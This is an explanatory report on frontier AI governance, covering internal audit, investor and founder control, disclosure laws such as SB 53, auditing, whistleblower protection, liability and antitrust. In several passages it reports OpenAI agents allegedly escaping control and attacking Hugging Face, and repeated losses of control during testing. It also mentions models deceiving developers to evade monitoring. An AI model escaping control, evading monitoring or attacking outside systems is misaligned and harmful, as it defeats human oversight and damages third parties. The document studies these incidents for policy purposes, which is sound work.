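### Auditors who report to the board

Even an expert committee can't oversee what it doesn't know about. OpenAI's former directors complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. An internal audit team addresses this problem by checking whether risk management works and reporting to the board instead of to senior management.

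In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains how companies usually divide the work of managing risk. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks first. Risk and compliance staff help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors do neither job, so they can check both groups and tell the board what they find. They can also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

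Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three levels at which auditors could work.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests and safeguards reflect how the model really behaves | Fast | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and security work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
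| Governance | Whether safety reviews, approvals and escalation work as the company says | Slowest | Low |

The cheapest level of audit may be the most useful to a board. For example, an auditor who compared two dates could have caught the early release in India that a former OpenAI employee described. A system-level audit might have caught the misconfiguration that connected Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the open internet.

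Schuett reviews studies of other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Careful companies may also be more likely to have good auditors, so the studies don't prove that the auditors caused the improvement. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), an earlier version of Schuett's article, reports a survey of AI experts in which 86% of 51 respondents agreed that developers should have an internal audit team. The leading developers did not appear to have one then. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' company-wide governance, as opposed to particular models or security systems.

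Frequent model releases make auditing difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year could miss three releases. More frequent audits take up more of the safety staff's time. Auditors also need to see sensitive technical information to do the job well, and each person with access is another possible source of leaks.

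Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal auditors. AI companies add to this risk by paying staff in shares, since an auditor with millions of dollars in shares could lose money by reporting a problem that delays a model. A board could reduce the conflict by paying auditors in cash and deciding itself whom to hire and dismiss, though it would still have to act on their reports.

### Control by people who own no shares

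Weiss uses the term "alignment stewards" for people who hold power over a company on the public's behalf and have no financial stake in it, such as Anthropic's trustees. Weiss thinks the idea is sound but "very fragile", because investors who lack votes may still control something the company can't do without.

In Weiss's example, a steward controls a start-up that is about to run out of money. A safety feature would raise its product's value to society by 10 units. The investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

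| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Steward's choice without the threat | Steward's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the steward gives in for an unselfish reason, since the less safe product is still better for society than no product. Only a steward who put safety above everything else could ignore the threat, but that steward would also block products that do more good than harm.

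The example works only if the investor's threat is believable. An investor who closes a company loses money too, and a company with other willing investors can refuse. The threat would therefore work better against a small start-up than against Anthropic.

Weiss's second objection is that stewards usually understand the technology less well than the founders do. They might block a harmless model because they distrust the founders, or miss a danger that the founders would have noticed. Even a founder who wants to make money could be the better judge of a highly technical risk. But a founder's knowledge protects the public only if the founder acts on it, and stewards can get some of that knowledge from independent experts and auditors.

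Weiss also doubts that caps on investors' returns make them more careful. In the earlier invented example, the cap changed the fund's choice because the fund wanted only a return on its shares. A technology company may care more about selling computing power or getting early access to a model. A high cap may not matter to anyone. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, Microsoft could have collected $1.3 trillion on the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. A low cap can discourage investors from paying for safety work now if it keeps them from sharing in the value that work adds later.

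Investors accept unusual structures when they badly want to invest. Anthropic's $580 million Series B was about 25 times the median for that stage, by the figures Weiss cites. When a company needs more money, investors gain bargaining power and ask for changes, as they did at OpenAI. Fortune's *the new extreme in founder friendly deals complete board control* (2025) describes the same pattern for founders' special voting rights on boards, which tend to be replaced by conventional terms if the company's performance is mediocre. A mission structure is therefore likely to come under the most pressure when the company is short of money, which is also when it has the strongest reason to hurry.

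### When staff and suppliers can leave

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies gradually abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder knows their decision won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who want to keep control then have a reason to pollute before a bidder appears.

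Extra votes for founders can block an unwanted takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies have concentrated on this threat from shareholders and neglected a bigger one from their staff and computing suppliers, who also own shares or rights to future profits. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want growth as much as any investor and can cripple the company by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

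This fits what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, but the chapter describes its account of the board's defeat as speculation, and employees later gave other reasons for backing Altman. Staff can also leave because they think a company is too careless, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. The argument is strongest where employees have most of their wealth in one company's shares, as many at Anthropic probably do.

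### Pay that depends on safety

If shares give employees a reason to hurry, a company could tie some of those shares to safety. *Amoral Drift* suggests performance share units, which are promises to deliver shares, typically after three years, with the number depending on results. Employees would get more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

The award would have to be large to matter. Suppose an employee with $16 million in Anthropic shares would lose a $1 million award if the company skipped a set of tests. If skipping them raised the share price by 10%, the employee would gain $1.6 million and still be $600,000 better off. For a co-founder with $20 billion in shares, the gain would be $2 billion, so no normal award would make a difference.

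Good targets are also hard to write. *Amoral Drift* cites research showing that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social goals in their pay plans, which suggests that boards set easy ones. The worst effects of a model may appear long after the three years end. Cutting pay after accidents could also encourage staff to hide them. A company could avoid that by rewarding people for completing tests and reporting problems, and by asking someone outside management, such as Anthropic's trust, to judge the results.

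A company could also raise money through loans and pay staff and suppliers in cash. One type of loan has a low interest rate but turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. If the lender received new shares equal to a tenth of the existing shares, the other owners' stakes would shrink by about 9%, which would give them a reason to defend the mission. But few lenders would accept low interest for a good cause, and frontier developers need tens of billions of dollars. The contract would also have to define abandonment. Anthropic and a lender, for example, might well have disagreed about whether the company abandoned its mission when it dropped its promise to pause training.

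### Conditions in investment contracts

Investors already use contracts to control companies. OpenAI's investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new legal structure, and an investor could in principle make funding conditional on safety tests. Weiss notes that a recent change in Delaware law expressly allows a company to sign a contract requiring a shareholder's consent before it takes a specified action. Such a contract could require consent before the company releases a model that has not passed a named test. Courts have not yet settled how far these contracts can limit directors.

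About 85% of the start-up charters filed in 2022 followed one model document, according to research that Weiss cites. Adding an optional safety clause to that document would make it much easier for investors to ask for one.

Investors would first have to want change. Fan told Blanding that newer kinds of start-up investor, such as hedge funds and technology companies' investment arms, often don't insist on board seats and sometimes do less due diligence (checks before investing) than they should. Competition for places in funding rounds would explain such leniency. However, this is one scholar's view of start-ups in general, not a measurement of how often investors check AI safety.

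A company could also put a testable promise in its charter. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture capital firm Variant, says that no court has ever held a public benefit corporation to its mission, partly because most missions are too vague to break. It suggests promises such as releasing frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. At a listed Delaware company, shareholders with a combined $2 million in shares could sue to enforce the promise, although they could win only a court order to change the company's conduct, not money. The promise would need careful wording, because a test that is demanding today may be easy for every model in two years, and a developer might choose an easy test from the start.

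### Shareholder resolutions

Shareholders in a listed company can propose a resolution for the annual meeting, usually asking the board to publish a report or change a policy. Most resolutions are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if a majority votes in favor. A large vote can still influence directors who might lose their seats, but a founder with most of the votes can keep those directors in place.

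In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple, which has no controlling founder, supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI. The proposal came from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions. The table shows the overall result at three AI developers if a proposal had the same level of support among other voting shareholders, everyone voted, and the founders used their controlling votes against it. For Anthropic, "other shareholders" means all Class A holders.

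| Developer | Votes held by other shareholders | Result with 37.5% of those votes | Support needed among them to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 39% | 15% | 64% |
| Anthropic | 49.9% | 19% | 50% |
| SpaceX | 18% | 7% | Impossible |

The last column matters because thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020 let a company leave a repeated proposal off the ballot if it had won less than 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second time or 25% after three or more attempts. A founder's votes can therefore defeat a proposal and help keep it from coming back. Results at these companies are more informative without the founder's votes, since 15% support at Meta would mean that more than a third of the other votes favored the proposal.

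OpenAI's investors can't use this route while the company is private. Amazon and Google can't use it at Anthropic either, because their shares have no general vote.

### What would survive a change of mind?

xAI dropped its benefit-corporation status within about a year, without announcing it. Any measure that a founder can adopt alone is open to the same treatment.

| Measure | Who can adopt it | Who can end or ignore it |
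|---|---|---|
| Safety committee, internal audit, safety-linked pay | The board | The board, or a founder who can replace the directors |
| Safety test in the charter | The board and shareholders | The same people |
| Control by a trust or nonprofit | Founders, usually with investors' agreement | Depends on the terms; at Anthropic, all seven founders and a shareholder majority |
| Investor's veto over releases | The company and the investor | Both together, while the contract lasts |
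| Loan that turns into shares | The company and the lender | The company, if it accepts the cost; otherwise both together |
| Advisory shareholder resolution | A majority of votes | The board |

In practice, the boards of Meta and SpaceX need their founders' continuing consent for measures that a board can adopt by itself. At Anthropic, the four directors elected by the trust could create an internal audit team even if the founders objected. OpenAI's Foundation could also insist on one through the directors it appoints.

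A veto or a special loan gives someone outside the company a right that the founders can't cancel alone, but the value of that right depends on who holds it. A venture capital fund might give up a veto in exchange for cheaper shares in the next round. A charity with no shares would have less reason to sell the right, but it would need enough money and technical staff to know when to use it.

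## Which laws could change the incentives?

A founder who controls the board can cancel most voluntary safeguards, and a company that keeps expensive ones may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law can help with both problems, because it binds every company it covers until legislators change it. The laws in force or under discussion make companies disclose more, submit to outside checks, protect staff who speak up, or pay for the harm they cause.

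### What developers must disclose

A developer that publishes worrying test results may look worse than rivals that publish nothing. A law requiring all developers to publish their results would reduce that disadvantage and make failing to report a violation.

California's SB 53 was the first American law of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies say. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

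| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties only for the most capable, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
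| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | Broadly as in California; independent audits every year from 2028 | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | – | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
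| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | – | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) summarises the Californian duties, as does the law firm ZwillGen. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the New York and Illinois laws.

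All three state laws focus on extreme harm. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company's framework does not have to cover smaller risks.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report the attack would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived it in that way. The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU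 AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, this covers breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

### Are the fines large enough?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day, enough to cover California's largest fine for a single violation in about eight minutes. Delaying a new model by one day would cost the company about $7 million, even on the lowest estimate in the earlier calculation. If a missing safety test were the only thing delaying a launch, paying the fine would be much cheaper than waiting for the test.

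The EU's largest fine for a company with revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue. A fine of that size could change a decision if the company expected the regulator to find the violation and impose a fine close to the maximum.

California's fines can add up if a company breaks several rules. The company may also lose money if a violation becomes public, because customers can leave and people harmed by a model can use the company's broken promise as evidence in court.

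### The first alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following its own safety rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised, in a framework it published in May, to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of the ratings.

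OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. That is a reasonable answer on cyberattacks, since the public got much the same information under another name, but a poor one on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

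The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. To stop companies from avoiding such promises, legislators could set a minimum list of risks to assess and results to publish.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the Midas Project. He began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16.

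The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that the company had ignored or missed signs of their escape for weeks. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that a subpoena can bring out information that voluntary reports omit. The state complains that OpenAI still refuses to describe all the incidents.

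The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Those older laws offer stronger remedies. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profit from the risky ones. The amount OpenAI gave up would grow with its gain from taking the risk, whereas SB 53's fine does not. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

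### Who should pay the auditor?

Disclosure laws do little good if the disclosures are wrong. An outside auditor can check them using information the company has good reason to keep secret, such as details of its security.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

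Their audits would cover a company's security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. Including internal models matters because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Audits would also expire when the facts behind them changed, since a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days.

An early version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law left out the audits. Illinois has since required them starting in 2028, which gives auditors two years less to prepare than the California draft would have.

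In most industries the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and one known for being strict may struggle to find others. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, the year before Enron's accounting fraud came to light. More than half of that was for work other than the audit.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from an experiment on pollution in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire environmental auditors. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report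 falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

A state could copy this by charging every large developer a fee and choosing the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder in AI, since few organisations can audit a frontier model and a developer might reasonably object to an auditor with ties to a competitor. Checking an auditor's work would also take more skill, because judging whether a model might escape its developer's control is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

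Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to supervise auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron's collapse. Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from compulsory audits. Their warning about payment is more convincing because it runs against the interests of a growing audit business.

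### Whom do whistleblower laws protect?

Staff can report problems that an auditor never sees, but they may lose their jobs for it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law, and from making rules that prevent such reports. ZwillGen notes that this protection extends to anonymous reports. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

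The protection has three important gaps. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor, or an engineer who discovers a problem by chance, may not qualify. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to journalists. The reported danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which excludes most of the harm AI has done so far.

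Other employees have some protection under an older California law, which covers anyone who reports suspected legal violations to the government. SB 53 has made that protection more useful because a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework, and any employee can report that. This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter.

EU law protects more people. Its general whistleblower rules have applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. They cover contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

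These laws do little to reduce staff's financial incentive to keep quiet. An employee with $16 million in Anthropic shares can't be fired for reporting a dangerous model to the state, but the report could reduce the value of those shares by more than most people earn in a career.

### Making developers pay for harm to strangers

Liability directly addresses harm to outsiders. If a court makes a company pay for all the damage it carelessly causes, the company has a financial reason to prevent any accident that would cost less to prevent than to pay for.

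Suppose a safety measure would cost $200 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The measure prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A company with $100 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole accident, so it would buy the measure. A company with $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, however large the accident. The measure would save this company only $50 million on average, so the company wouldn't buy it.

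Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of an accident by *d*, the accident would cost *H*, and the company has assets of *A*. The measure is worth *dH* to society, but if *H* is larger than *A*, it is worth at most *dA* to the company. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay what a court might order.

Compulsory insurance can help because the company pays the premium before anything goes wrong. If the small company had to insure itself for $50 billion, buying the safety measure would cut a fair premium by $500 million, so the company would buy it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect companies and refuse to cover reckless ones.

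But insurance also makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to meet formal requirements without reducing risk. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish a company for products that fail them.

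Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. They would then share the cost of one another's accidents, which would give each a reason to watch the others. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it owned alone, because the developer would only be moving money between its own accounts. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

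### When the damage is larger than the company

Large developers are less likely than start-ups to be judgment-proof. Anthropic, for example, has enough cash and credit to pay for a $50 billion accident.

The company could not pay for an engineered pandemic that cost the world $5 trillion. Its full market value of about $1.6 trillion would cover less than a third, and much of that value would vanish as soon as investors heard the news, because it depends on profits the company has not yet earned. A developer might also expect the government to rescue it, which Trout lists as another reason to take too little care.

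Insurance raises the limit on what a company can pay but doesn't remove it. American nuclear operators, for example, buy about $500 million of cover for each reactor site, and together they must contribute to a pool of around $16 billion after a major accident. The law caps their liability at roughly that total. The Fukushima disaster cost several times as much. A similar pool for AI developers would give them a reason to prevent accidents that cost up to its limit, but no additional reason to prevent costlier ones.

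Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so they may charge a dangerous company too little. And if an AI system killed most of humanity, there would be nobody left to sue. Liability and insurance are therefore most useful for serious accidents that society could recover from. For anything worse, the law has to require tests or stop a project before the accident happens.

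### Why slowing down alone is difficult

Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to spend three more months testing a model. The table shows one company's profit, using invented figures.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Company releases now | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The company makes more money by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and earn $5 billion each, although they would earn $8 billion each if both waited. A fine of more than $3 billion for releasing early would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. California's $1 million fine would make no difference. The EU's maximum fine of about $2 billion would make releasing and waiting equally profitable if the rival waited, but the company would still release if it expected the rival to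 release.

Employees of the leading developers described this problem in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. It says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories want governments and companies to be able to slow down if they need to, but the statement does not ask anyone to do so immediately. One signatory commented that this would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

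Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from the same problem but look for a step that one company can take alone. They want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a project, who outside it checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop projects, which somebody has already used or tested.

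OpenAI could answer part of the first question by naming Zico Kolter, whose committee can halt a release. The second question is harder for any American developer to answer, because outside evaluators can usually warn or publish but not stop anything.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with publication, then have companies sign contracts that let outsiders stop a project, and finally turn those arrangements into law. They examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging, but the list probably leaves out many safeguards that nobody copied and that have since been forgotten. Publication would leave the profits in the table unchanged. It would mainly help outsiders see who had made a bad decision, which might make that person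 more careful.

### What Amodei proposed in November

Dario Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that binds all frontier developers at once. His November essay, which also announced Anthropic's training delay, sets out five principles for that law. Parekh summarises them, and Lifland quotes most of them in full.

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would publish serious incidents.
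2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would have to test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
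5. Developers could not train or release models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The second and fifth principles would most change the companies' choice in the invented example, because neither company could gain from the other's caution by releasing an unsafe model. The fourth addresses the race to use new models in companies' own research, which customers don't see and a release rule would not stop.

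Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they obey the new rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points, but adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but thinks it is too short. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He also doubts that an American law is enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last, so the two countries would need an agreement. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the right choices can make the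 risks very small, and he opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The political prospects are mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his call outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have backed calls for a bill, but the White House may resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

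### Is a joint slowdown legal?

The companies could try to solve the problem without Congress by agreeing to slow down together. American antitrust law makes that risky, because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a joint slowdown gives subscribers less for their money. They say the coordination began to take shape with the employees' July statement, and they cite its line about competitive pressure as evidence. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI,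 SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason to treat competition itself as unreasonable.

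Their claim that the companies agreed to anything is weaker. A company can praise a rival's essay without promising to follow it. OpenAI first paused in August, before the alleged agreement, and Anthropic delayed training in November, for a different length of time and a different purpose. These look more like separate decisions. The law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, so supporting Amodei's bill would be much safer than carrying out its terms by private agreement.

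Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing safety with each other. Amodei anticipated this problem in September, when he wrote that the government should mediate such talks or at least enable them. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reported that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing a new method for testing models, which helps everyone, from agreeing on release dates, which could also hide an attempt to keep prices high.

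### Do strict rules protect the companies that ask for them?

In June, Amodei called for government powers to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

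The accusation has an economic basis. If tests, audits and lawyers cost every covered company $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.03% for Anthropic. Large companies can also afford to lobby over the details. To avoid burdening smaller companies, the state laws exempt those with revenue below $500 million from most duties, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether these thresholds spare them the costs.

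Some of Amodei's proposals seem poorly suited to protecting a leading company. A waiting period would stop Anthropic from using its best model for research for two or three months, while a company below the frontier could keep working and catch up. Compulsory testing by licensed organisations would more plausibly favour leading companies, especially if testers are scarce and large companies book them first. A government could reduce that advantage by paying for small companies' tests.

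Exempting small companies also carries a safety risk. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to put off selling products, could train a dangerous model without reaching $500 million in revenue. If it used enough computing power, California would still require it to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes fines only for large developers.
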